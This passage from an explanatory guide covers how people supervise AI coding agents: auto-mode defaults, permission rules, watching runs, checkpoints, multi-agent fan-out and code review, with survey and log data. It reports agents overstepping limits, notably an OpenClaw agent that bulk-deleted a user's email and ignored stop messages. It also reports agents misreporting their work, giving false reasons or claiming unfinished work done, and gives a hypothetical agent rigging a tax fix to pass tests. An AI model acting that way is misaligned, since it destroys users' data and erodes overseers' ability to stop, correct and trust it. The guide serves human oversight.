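| Auto mode | 100,000 | 4,000 | 2.4% | 96 |

Something like this could happen if sessions were flagged just because the reviewer blocked an action. Many auto mode sessions would then enter the sample even though no harm had occurred, and the percentage would fall. A bias in the opposite direction is also possible.

Users also chose their own mode at the time. Those who turned on auto mode may have had safer tasks, better backups or more experience, or they may have given their agents longer and riskier work. The model that graded the sessions could also have made different mistakes for each mode. The gap appeared at every level of severity that Anthropic tested, so it is less likely to depend on how the company defined serious harm, but this does not correct for differences between the users or their work. The comparison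 is compatible with auto mode being safer than ordinary manual approval, but it cannot show by how much or rule out the reverse. A convincing test would randomly assign similar users to each mode and count harm in all their sessions.

### From an option to the default

On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default a week later for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team subscriptions. Large organisations and developers paying through Anthropic's programming interface still had to choose it. That exception had ended for most of them by late November, when Anthropic's documentation listed auto mode as the starting mode on every plan for people using a current version in a terminal or VS Code. Users can pick another mode, administrators can turn auto mode off, and organisations with the settings for US health-privacy law still start with manual approval.

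On October 22, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the same three subscriptions. This took automatic review well beyond coding. Anthropic noted that its published safety data was specific to Claude Code, so those error rates may not apply to email, documents or purchases. Version history can't recall a sent message, and people are even less likely to have written down the limits they care about outside coding, such as which relative should not hear some news.

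OpenAI has been more cautious about its default. As of September 2026, its *Permission modes* recommended asking the user for approval for most tasks, and users of the ChatGPT desktop app had to turn on Auto-review in settings before they could select it.

### Combining the methods

These methods fail in different cases, so the shop's developer can use them together. A sandbox with a disposable database protects customer data from the test script. A deny rule can block the usual command for deleting branches from the server, and an ask rule can restore the approval prompt for each release to customers. The developer can state the task's limits in the first message, and an automatic reviewer can then handle the remaining requests to leave the sandbox.

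OpenAI advises people who get too many reviews to adjust the sandbox before loosening any rules, for instance by adding a folder the agent regularly needs. An allow rule for `npm test` is reasonable once the tests can reach only the disposable database. If the developer added the rule before restricting the tests' database access, the script would run against the shared database without a prompt. Auto mode would not review it either, because narrow allow rules take effect before the reviewer does.

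## Watching a running agent and stepping in

Rules, sandboxes and automatic reviewers check one action at a time. An agent can pass every check and still spend twenty minutes rewriting the wrong part of the online shop's code. Someone watching the run can notice this and step in, if they look at the right moment and have a way to stop the agent.

### Watching and waiting

Park and colleagues observed that developers alternated between watching a run and waiting for it to finish. Some also sent the agent extra prompts while watching, without stopping it.

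Watching an agent work and waiting for it to finish can both be uncomfortable. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who had to wait between 15 seconds and several minutes for their agents. They asked each person to walk through two or three recent waits, which is more reliable than asking about general habits. Ten regularly watched the agent to catch errors, but this often felt like wasted time. Eleven switched to another work task, and seven mentioned their phones or social media. They didn't know how long the wait would last, so they couldn't choose an activity to fit it, and they often spent longer on the other activity than they intended.

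Watching a running agent sometimes lets the user catch a mistake. One interviewee saw that the agent was "looking at the wrong folder" and stopped it. But most interviewees found the record of the agent's work hard to follow, and one regularly missed the end of a run despite watching for it.

A running agent is hard to follow partly because of how much it writes. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of coding agents producing 34 to 47 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, six to nine times as fast as the average adult, who reads about 5. Agents pause while tests run, but the paper also cites an Anthropic estimate of about 3,200 words for a single task, which would take around 13 minutes to read. In practice, people who watch an agent read only some of its output, and 42.1% of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they sometimes cut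 short or skip the agent's reasoning because of time, tiredness or its length.

The agent's written reasoning can also be wrong. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that about 10% of the time the agent gave, with full confidence, a mistaken account of why it had done something. A user with limited time to read is better off checking the commands and changed files.

Pu and colleagues tried to make waiting time more useful with a side panel that reads the run and points out decisions the agent has made without being told to. In a test with 16 people, the panel helped participants notice gaps in their instructions before the run ended, and they spent less time on other things. They also found the work more mentally demanding. Some of the effort went into thinking about the task and some into working out what the panel's suggestions meant.

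### Signs that a run is going wrong

Since nobody can read everything, people rely on cues that take only a glance.

The most useful cue is the direction of the work. If the shop's developer asked for a fix to the double tax charge and the agent is reading the login code, it may have misunderstood the task. One Reddit user quoted by Park and colleagues skims the agent's messages to "spot how it deviates in an unwanted direction". A more specific cue is the agent opening unexpected files, and 26.2% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they watch which files it reads.

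Run time and the number of messages exchanged are even easier to check. One of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees said that after 30 minutes to an hour the agent "starts doing random things". That interviewee was describing agents from mid-2025, and long runs are more common now, so a run's length should be compared with that of similar recent tasks. For example, if a fix normally takes three minutes, it is worth checking on the agent after fifteen.

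Repeated failure is the remaining cue to step in. An agent that has tried three similar fixes for the same failing test may lack information that the developer could supply in a sentence.

All these cues raise false alarms. The login code might contain a tax setting, and a long run may just mean slow tests, so looking at the latest changes before stopping the agent is usually worthwhile. The cues also work best for trouble that builds up over several minutes. A single command that empties a database gives no such warning, and neither does an agent that quickly and neatly makes the wrong change to how the shop rounds tax.

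Once the developer has found a real problem, they can correct the agent while it works or stop it and start again. Correction is quicker if it succeeds. But two of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees found it inefficient and unreliable, and one of them said the agent "doesn't get back on track", so they would stop it, rewrite the prompt and restart. Park and colleagues' developers also went back to planning when they found a fundamental problem. It is reasonable to correct the agent when it lacks a fact, such as the name of the right folder, and to restart when it has already built several steps on a wrong assumption.

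### How much people watch

The studies seem to disagree about whether people watch their agents at all.

| Study | Date of data or publication | Participants | What they reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhanorkar and colleagues | July–August 2025 | 17 developers, interviewed | Rarely monitored in real time |
| Wu and colleagues | August–September 2026 | 203 developers, surveyed | 57% watch the output and intervene when needed |
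| Salerno and colleagues | 2026 | 107 practitioners, surveyed | 69.2% interrupt, redirect or stop the agent; 40.2% let it run with little monitoring |
| Pu and colleagues | October 2026 | 12 daily users, interviewed | 10 often watch; 11 switch to other work |

Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that small tasks explain their result. Longer tasks might lead to more watching, but they also give people more reason to leave, which could reduce it. Some Reddit users in Park and colleagues' study said that a strong plan let them leave agents running for days without interruption.

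The date may matter too, because the 2025 interviews took place about a year before the surveys, and both the agents and their users changed in between. No study asked the same people twice, so nobody can separate the effect of time from differences in jobs, employers and tools.

The most convincing explanation is that the questions differed. Asking people in an interview to describe their work shows roughly how much of it is watching, while a survey option such as "watch and intervene when needed" only shows that they do it at all. A developer who glances at the screen twice in a ten-minute run, and stops one run a week, could choose that option and also tell an interviewer that they rarely monitor. Salerno and colleagues' figures support this explanation. The shares for intervening and for little monitoring add up to 109%, so at least 9% of respondents chose both. In Pu and colleagues'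 interviews, nearly everyone both intervened and did little monitoring.

All four studies also rely on self-reports. The surveys support the conclusion that most developers sometimes step in during a run, but they give little evidence of how much of the run developers see.

### Why people interrupt and why the agent stops

Researchers can measure how often people step in by studying usage logs. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on two kinds of records from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code records let the researchers follow whole sessions, but only in a single product used mostly for programming. The other records came from Anthropic's public programming interface, which other companies use to build agents on its models. These covered thousands of customers and many kinds of work, but the researchers examined the 998,481 tool calls individually because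 they could not reliably group them into sessions.

The researchers couldn't read the records for privacy reasons, so they had Claude sort them. Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns from Claude Code to identify why people stopped the agent. The results therefore depend on a model's judgment of why someone pressed stop. The researchers also can't tell from the records whether anyone was watching an uninterrupted run.

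Users interrupted about 5% to 9% of turns, with experienced users towards the higher end. At that rate, someone who goes through 50 turns in a day would interrupt between two and five of them. This is broadly consistent with the surveys, because most developers can intervene regularly and still let the great majority of turns run uninterrupted. Many turns last less than a minute.

| Why people interrupted Claude | Share | Why Claude stopped itself | Share |
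|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% | To offer a choice of approaches | 35% |
| It was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
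| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

The two most common reasons for interrupting resemble the cues of odd direction and long run time. They also fit the survey by Wu and colleagues, in which people most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task, and 54% did so because its approach was wrong or overcomplicated. Fewer stepped in because the agent was about to change files it should leave alone (35%) or because of a risky command (34%). People seem to supervise running agents mostly to get the right result, and to a lesser extent for safety.

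In at least 19% of the interruptions in Anthropic's sample, the agent was not obviously at fault, and the person stepped in because they had enough help, wanted to take over or had changed their mind. The number of interruptions is therefore a poor measure of how many errors people catch.

Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often as tasks became more complex. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Interruptions also rose with complexity, but more slowly. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as its planning mode may affect the count.

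In the public interface data, some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Harder work gets less human attention per step, so more depends on the agent raising problems itself, which it can do only when it detects that it is unsure. An agent that wrongly assumes the shop's prices include tax will not ask whether they do.

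### When the agent should check in

Each question interrupts the user, and if the user has gone to do something else, the agent sits idle until they return. If the agent guesses wrong instead, all the work that depends on the guess may have to be redone.

For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first had eight people use agents for five tasks, such as booking travel and turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven disliked checking only at the end. Checking every step was no better, and one participant would "rather do it" themselves. When something went wrong, people usually checked whether the result was right, looked back for the error, corrected it and had the agent redo what followed. Zhou and colleagues then built a model that places intermediate checkpoints where they should minimise the total time these steps take.

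Forty-eight people then supervised agents both with the model's checkpoints and with a single check at the end. Checkpoints cut completion time by about 14%, and 39 of the 48 preferred them.

A simplified version shows where the saving comes from. Suppose a job has 30 steps of one minute each, and a check takes two minutes. If any step since the last check went wrong, the agent repeats that whole stretch. With *k* steps between checks and a probability *p* of error at each step, the expected time in minutes is:

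expected time = (30 ÷ *k*) × (*k* + 2) ÷ (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

The first part is the number of stretches, and the second is the time to run and check one. Dividing by the chance that a stretch is free of errors accounts for repeated stretches. The error rates here are invented.

| When the user checks | Minutes, with a 3% chance of error per step | Minutes, with a 0.5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| After every step | 93 | 90 |
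| Every 5 steps | 49 | 43 |
| Every 10 steps | 49 | 38 |
| Only at the end | 80 | 37 |

With the less reliable agent, checking very often and checking only at the end both waste time, but checking every five steps takes about as long as checking every ten. With the more reliable agent, checking only at the end is about as fast as any other schedule. Zhou and colleagues wrote about agents that completed 30% to 60% of long benchmark tasks. Agents have improved a great deal since, so the 14% saving may be smaller today on the same tasks, but people now also give agents longer tasks.

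The calculation assumes that checks catch every error and that the agent can redo any step. But the agent can't unsend an email it sent at step 4. Evenly spaced checkpoints are therefore poorly suited to work with lasting effects, where the check belongs just before the irreversible action.

In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code, slightly more than the share who wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Developers also tended to want check-ins for the kinds of problems that had made them step in before. Of those who had intervened because a run used too much time or money, 63% wanted the agent to pause when it used more than expected, compared with 20% of the others. The researchers found no such link for risky commands.

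The shop's developer might ask the agent to stop once it has found the cause of the double tax, because all the later work depends on that diagnosis. It should also stop before touching the shared database, and if the job runs past 20 minutes. The developer can review the edits in between later.

### Supervising several agents

Many developers start another agent while they wait for the first. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 researchers and developers at Microsoft Research who regularly do this, half of them PhD interns. On average, they spent 45% of their coding time running several sessions at once, and eight usually ran three. One, who ran five or six, was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". Participants missed agents that had stalled or needed an answer, and lost track of which session was doing what.

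Robotics researchers have a formula for how many machines one person can run, called fan-out. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) credits the idea to Olsen and Goodrich (2003). It uses the time a robot can be left alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and the time a person must spend on it before leaving it again:

agents per person = time alone ÷ attention time + 1

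Suppose each of the shop's agents can work alone for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of the developer's attention. While one agent works, the developer can attend to four others, so the developer can keep 12 ÷ 3 + 1 = 5 agents busy. If each agent needs 6 minutes of attention because its changes are harder to review, the number falls to 3. If each agent works for only 45 seconds and then needs 90 seconds of reading and reply, the number is 1.5, so a second agent would spend much of its time waiting.

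The result is an upper limit, since it leaves the developer no spare time and assumes that the agents need attention one at a time. If all five finish together, the last waits 12 minutes. The wait only causes a delay if the agent has stopped, but an agent that has gone wrong and is still running can do damage the whole time.

Switching between agents also takes time. If the developer needs 2 minutes to remember what each agent was doing, the attention time rises from 3 minutes to 5, and the ceiling falls from 5 agents to 3.4. Trust matters as well. *Human-Robot Interaction using VAHR* (2023) describes the argument that people keep attending to a robot they don't trust even after sending it off to work alone. The formula assumes the agents are alike and independent, but two coding agents may edit the same file.

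*Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that in Olsen and Wood's simulated search tasks, the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight. Olsen and Wood expected that number to depend heavily on the task. The figure for Long and colleagues' developers is much lower, at around three. Reading unfamiliar code probably takes more attention than giving a simulated robot its next destination.

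A developer can supervise more agents at once if each needs less attention, and better tools help with this. Long and colleagues built a dashboard that shows which agents are working, finished or waiting for input, along with a planning tool and a log of each run. In short coding tasks, 16 developers completed 63% more tickets (small units of work) per unit of time with these tools than without them, and ran one more agent at their peak. They also reported that keeping track of the agents took less effort, but they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting them.

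That result shows a weakness in using fan-out as a target. A developer can also shorten attention time by reading less, which raises the number of agents the formula allows. The formula gives the number of agents a person can keep busy, which may be more than the number whose work they can judge properly.

### When stopping comes too late

In February 2026, Summer Yue lost control of an agent while she was paying attention to it. Yue was the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab (Krebs on Security, 2026). She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can direct from a messaging app. In posts reproduced by Willison, she said she had asked it to look through her inbox, suggest what to archive or delete, and do nothing until she told it to.

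The agent began deleting messages in bulk. Yue's screenshot shows her asking at 6:00 PM what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02, and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept issuing commands. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote, and she ran to the computer where it was running. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her message telling the agent that it stopped only when she shut down every process there.

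According to Yue, her inbox was too large for the model's working text, so the product condensed the session and lost her instruction to wait. The same request had worked well on a test inbox that was too small to trigger the condensing. Yan cites the case as a warning that a person may intervene too late once the agent is acting alone.

Yue noticed the problem and knew what she wanted to happen, so watching more closely would have helped her little. Her messages to the agent had no effect because they were just more text for it to process, and she needed a control that would end the program. The damage in such a case is roughly the agent's speed multiplied by the time the user takes to notice the problem and stop the agent. At a hypothetical rate of two messages a second, an agent would remove 360 messages in three minutes. Some of Yue's may have been recoverable, since one of the commands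 described moving them to the trash.

In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is still about 8,000 actions that stopping the agent afterwards would not have undone.

Permission to read the inbox but not delete from it would have kept the agent from deleting email even after it lost its instruction. If an agent does need to be able to delete, its user should learn beforehand how to stop it from wherever they will be, and test this on a harmless task. They should also check what the stop control actually stops. If the shop's agent has already sent a long deletion command to the database server, closing the agent on the developer's laptop may not stop the server from carrying it out.

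## Reviewing finished work

When the agent stops, the developer has to accept the work, send it back or fix it by hand. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73.9% of practitioners said they review an agent's changes manually. Reviewing covers several checks, and each finds faults that the others miss.

### Five checks, in order

The table applies the checks to the online shop's double-tax fix, in an order that puts the quickest one first.

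| Check | A fault it can reveal | A fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the result with the request | The agent also redesigned the checkout page | The new total is wrong for some orders |
| Read the changed lines | The code rounds tax at the wrong step | An outside payment service adds tax too |
| Run the tests | The fix has broken refunds | Gift cards fail, but no test covers them |
| Try the feature | The receipt still lists the tax twice | Only rare combinations of discounts fail |
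| Inspect the record of actions | The test script emptied the shared database | The code itself is wrong |

Comparing the result with the request catches both missing and extra work. It was the most common check in Wu and colleagues' survey of developers, where 63% compared output with requirements. In the same survey, 41% often saw agents claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken. One Reddit user quoted by Park and colleagues treats anything outside the plan as a problem, "even if the extra thing looks reasonable on its own".

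Reading the changed lines (56% do this) is the main way to find faults that nobody thought to test for, such as a password left in the code. But 55% of Wu and colleagues' respondents had difficulty reviewing large changes or changes across many files, and 51% struggled to spot problems in code that looked plausible.

Tests can find damage in parts of the program the developer would not have checked, but they cover only the situations someone thought of. If the agent also wrote the tests, the developer needs to read them. Trying the feature afterwards takes a few minutes and shows what a customer would see.

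A record of the agent's actions shows effects that don't appear in the code, such as a deleted database or an opened password file. Only 20% of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they log or audit what agents do. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 67.0% said they check the agent's reasoning, logs or sequence of actions. Differences between the questions probably explain much of the gap, because scrolling back through a session counts as checking a log but hardly as auditing. A lasting record is more useful when someone discovers a deleted database two days later, and 57.9% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents wanted one.

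Reviewers who send work back have to repeat some of these checks. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they had to review everything again after each correction, because the agent might have changed other places too. Comparing the new version with the last one they reviewed leaves them less to read, but they still need to run all the tests.

### Four shortcuts

Few developers do all of this every time. Dhanorkar and colleagues found four shortcuts in their interviews. The two researchers who analysed them disagreed at first about whether the shortcuts were risky habits or ways of coping, but eventually agreed that they were imperfect but necessary ways to do a good enough review.

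Some developers treat the plan as a record of the work. One reads the plan, looks at the end result and doesn't care "what it does in between". This is reasonable when a departure from the plan would be obvious. For example, if the agent renames one field in six listed files, the developer can see that only those six changed. It fails when the agent runs into a problem. If the shop's agent can't get the tax function to work, it might halve the tax rate to make the test order come out right, and the plan would still read "correct the tax function".

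Others treat passed tests as proof. One interviewee argued that if people could guarantee that the tests captured everything the product's designers wanted, the code could be "a complete black box". The shop could come close to that where the right answers already exist, by recalculating thousands of past orders and comparing every total to the cent. But if the agent wrongly assumes that tax applies to the price before the discount, and writes both the code and the tests on that basis, every test will pass even though customers with discount codes are overcharged. Deadlines make this shortcut more tempting. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees, who had three hours to deliver, described testing the result and shipping it without reading anything.

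Skimming is the third shortcut. One developer glances at every method signature, the line that names a piece of code and lists its inputs, before sharing any work. Another has the agent draw a diagram of how data moves through a large change. Both are good ways to notice an unnecessary component or a missing file, and skimming may be enough for a throwaway prototype. But neither is likely to reveal that a discount meant for orders of $50 or more now applies only above $50, an error that one changed character can cause. The diagram may also repeat the agent's misreading of the code.

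Finally, developers defer to the agent on matters they don't know. One interviewee shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that "they looked legit". Accepting code because it looks right is fine for a chart in an internal report, since anyone can see whether the chart is right. It is a poor way to check code that encrypts customers' card details, because the shop can't tell badly encrypted data from well-encrypted data until someone steals it. Another interviewee gave two agents the same prompt and trusted the answer more when the agents agreed, which helps only if they don't make the same mistakes.

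A shortcut in reviewing is reasonable when a missed fault would soon be visible and easy to repair. This test is more useful than the developer's confidence, because a fault that looks plausible doesn't reduce that confidence.

### A lighter workload and harder work

Reviewers take these shortcuts partly because of the volume of code. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with the code agents produce. Half agreed that they sometimes approve agent-written code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, but Wu and colleagues did not ask how often they do this.

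Although 83% of respondents said agents had reduced their workload, 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely mentally demanding, and half reported both. The activities most often rated this way were understanding and reviewing code they had not written (59%), keeping track of changes across files, sessions or agents (58%), and dealing with uncertainty about whether the output was correct and complete (57%).

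These answers are compatible because an agent can remove four hours of fairly easy typing and leave one hour of concentrated reading, which is less work but more tiring per hour. One respondent said that mostly reviewing code instead of writing it changes how fatigue feels over a long week.

Tired developers may also review less well. Developers who found it demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks, or to handle approval requests and interruptions, agreed more strongly that they approve code they don't fully understand. The correlations are weak (0.24 and 0.22), and the effect could run the other way, since code that a developer never understood is harder to supervise later. Wu and colleagues recommend that managers count supervision as work and leave time for it, which seems right in either case.

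### What review records show

Pull request records show what reviewers wrote down, which may not be everything they did. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests to GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (bookmarks from users). They found no recorded review for 61% of them. Only AI tools had reviewed 59% of the rest. By their counts, people took part in reviewing about 16% of the total.

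People don't appear to neglect agents' work in particular, since within the same projects they took part in reviewing 30% of agent-written pull requests and 31% of human-written ones. However, about 26% of human comments on agent-written pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix an error, compared with 2% on human-written ones. The review rates can be too low or too high, because a developer can read a change carefully and merge it without writing anything, while a comment that says only "thanks" counts as human review.

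Pull requests made with an AI agent seem to get less review when a person opens them than when the agent does. Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) found in *On Autopilot?* that 79% of merged pull requests that people had opened with an agent's help had no review or comment from anyone else on the project, compared with about 20% for work done without AI. Newcomers' AI-assisted changes merged in about four hours on average, compared with almost four days for newcomers' unassisted changes. Yet pull requests opened by agents' own accounts nearly always drew a human response, and only 55% were merged. Other project members may assume that a person who submits an agent's work has already checked it. Gao and colleagues instead suspect that people use agents for easier jobs, but they did not test this.

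These two studies both draw on a dataset called AIDev, so they do not independently confirm each other. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that studies of this dataset have reached opposite conclusions about review effort, depending on which agents and projects they include.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. The company met the goal in ten months. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled.

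| Share of pull requests | At the start | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comments roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have already been close to the limit of how much they could review in detail, so they approved most of the extra work without commenting.

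After the goal was set, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others by the same author, after adjusting for month and size. They also drew about 9% more human comments. Most of the very fast merges in Gao and colleagues' data involved no outside review, so they don't contradict this finding. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that people exchanged 11.8% more rounds of review over AI-written code than over human-written code, but He and colleagues found no increase.

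Lighter review did not lead to a visible drop in quality at the company. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. These measures are coarse and would miss a security hole that nobody has found yet, or code that works but will be hard to change next year.

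### What reviewers' eyes do

It's impossible to tell from a log whether someone who approved work without comment spent ten minutes reading it or didn't read it at all. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto et al., 2026) measured reading directly by tracking the eyes of 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations as each reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool and showed the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Some participants saw a passage with the label and others saw the same passage without it, so any difference in how they read it came from what they believed about its origin.

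Participants spent longer looking at AI-labelled code. The increase was negligible for very short passages and reached about 15 seconds, or 60%, for a more complex 25-line passage. But their eyes moved across the code in steps of the same length with or without the label. Shorter steps indicate closer, line-by-line reading, so by this measure they were no more thorough. Many had said in interviews that they reviewed AI-labelled code more thoroughly, and 20 of the 32 said that their approach had not changed, but neither account quite matched the measurements.

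The extra time could still have been useful, since someone can look longer at a line because they are thinking about it. The researchers planted faults in the files but did not score whether participants found them, so the experiment can't show whether the extra time helped. Fourteen participants used the displayed prompt in their review, some as a requirement to check the code against and others as an explanation of what the code did. This suggests that developers could easily help colleagues review their code by including the original request in the pull request.

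### How much one person can read

The files in Khojah and colleagues' study averaged 77 lines, and participants had up to ten minutes for each, which works out to about 460 lines an hour. This figure comes from a time limit the researchers chose so that people could finish, not from a measured speed, but it gives a rough rate for careful reading of self-contained code.

Suppose the shop's agents produce 28 changes a day, each of 66 lines, the median size of an AI-written pull request in He and colleagues' study of one company. That makes 1,848 lines, or four hours of reading. If a quarter of the changes go back once and must be reread in full, the total is five hours. The real total would probably be higher, because a few very large changes can raise the average size well above the median.

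In an invented example, a reviewer has one hour, enough to check seven of 28 changes. Four of the 28 contain a serious fault. Seven affect payments, logins or customer data, and three of the four faults are among those seven.

| Method | Changes read | Time | Faulty changes read, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything | 28 | 4 hours | 4 |
| Read seven at random | 7 | 1 hour | 1 |
| Read the seven riskiest | 7 | 1 hour | 3 |
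| Read five of the riskiest and two others at random | 7 | 1 hour | 2.2 |

Reviewing the riskiest quarter of the changes catches more serious faults, on average, than reviewing a random quarter if more than a quarter of those faults are in the risky group. That is likely if "serious" means costly, since a fault in the payment code usually costs more than one in a page footer. But the changes have to be sorted correctly, and an edit to a shared settings file can look harmless and still break payments. A reviewer who reads only the risky group won't notice when a risky change has been left out of it. Reviewing the two random changes in the last row means catching fewer faults today, but it provides evidence about the changes that nobody normally reads.

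The table also overstates the benefit of reading everything, because it counts every faulty change that someone reads, even if they miss the fault. Reviewers are unlikely to be as attentive in the fourth hour as in the first. For a small team with a few changes a day, reading everything is still the simplest policy. For teams with more changes, He and colleagues advise deciding in advance which ones may go through without human review, and keeping track of the code that people no longer read.

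Review is also easier when the agent writes fewer lines. The shop's developer can ask for the smallest change that fixes the fault, and can send back an oversized change before reading it closely. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of respondents said they already pay extra attention to needless size or complexity when a pull request contains a lot of AI-written code.

### Review by a second model

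A model can read all 28 changes in minutes, and AI tools already review most pull requests at the company He and colleagues studied. Individual developers seem to depend on them less. Among Wu and colleagues' respondents, 12% relied on another AI tool to review code.

The main theoretical objection to having one model review another's work is that models may share blind spots. Two reviewers who each miss 30% of faults will together miss 9% (0.3 × 0.3) if their misses are unrelated, but still 30% if they always miss the same faults. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a writer and a reviewer from one model family are close to the second case because they share the same training. Without a separate statement of what the code should do, the reviewer can only check the code against itself.

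Experiments support a weaker version of this. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two separate reviews by Claude Opus 4.6, which had written the work, found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Two reviews by the same model also overlapped more (52%) than reviews by different models (37% to 46%).

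The gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, since the mixed pair did not do significantly better than GPT-5.4 reviewing twice. A cheaper model from a third company did no better than the original model reviewing its own work. Some records for the same-model results are also incomplete, and Song excluded one run because its origin was uncertain. Even the mixed pair missed more than 40% of the errors.

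Planted errors can't show whether a model overlooks its own mistakes. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used mistakes the models had made themselves. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each attempted 116 programming problems. Each model then reviewed both sets of answers and, if necessary, rewrote them, without running any code.

| Writer | Correct without review | After review by Claude | After review by GPT-5.5 |
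|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 repaired 21 of its own 33 wrong answers, and Claude repaired 26 of them. A model can therefore fix many of its own mistakes, although some of the repairs may only reflect luck on a second attempt. Review by a different model can also do harm. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's answers, it repaired 3 and broke 13 that had been correct. Claude working alone was about as accurate as Claude reviewing GPT-5.5's answers, and cost half as much. Newer models have replaced both, so these results are no longer a guide to which models to pair. They still support using the strongest available model to write the code before paying for a second one to review it, and having the reviewer report problems instead of rewriting the code.

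False alarms limit how much work AI reviewers save. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) tested 12 current models on matched pairs of correct and faulty chip designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. If those rates applied to the shop, where 24 of the 28 daily changes have no serious fault, the model with the fewest false alarms would wrongly reject about one change every two days, and the one with the most would reject about 14 a day. The developer would soon stop reading the latter's reports. More elaborate instructions may not help. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that such instructions can make models criticise correct code more. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, projects adopted only 16.6% of the changes that AI reviewers suggested, a significantly lower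 rate than for human reviewers.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents should replace human inspection. It accepts that a writing agent and a reviewing agent from the same model family may share blind spots, and proposes that several different agents must agree before a change goes through. That would let fewer faulty changes through but block more correct ones. If three agents each wrongly reject 10% of correct changes, independently of one another, requiring all three to approve would block 27% of correct changes. The paper also says that human reviewers who are unsure typically say so, while a model may approve without flagging any uncertainty. People seem to do this too, since half of Wu and colleagues' respondents sometimes approve code they don't fully understand.

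For now, an AI reviewer is better suited to adding checks than to replacing human ones. The shop's developer can give it the original request and the success criteria so that it can compare the code against them. When it reports a fault, the developer can check the report by running a test that tries to reproduce the fault. The AI can review the 21 lower-risk changes that nobody has time to read, while the developer reads the seven that affect payments, logins and customer data. A reviewer that receives only the changed lines will not discover that the test script emptied the database, so someone still has to check the record of actions.

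## How supervision loosens with experience, and when that is justified

People give agents more freedom as they get used to them. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

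Looser supervision could be a sensible response to a reliable agent or a careless response to tedious approval prompts. Both look much the same in usage records, so judging whether the change is justified requires other evidence and some idea of how useful a check is.

### How far supervision has loosened

Users have also loosened their settings. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of people actively using Claude Code in a terminal had written an allow rule for shell commands, and that this share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. About 62% had either used bypass mode, which skips nearly all checks, or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

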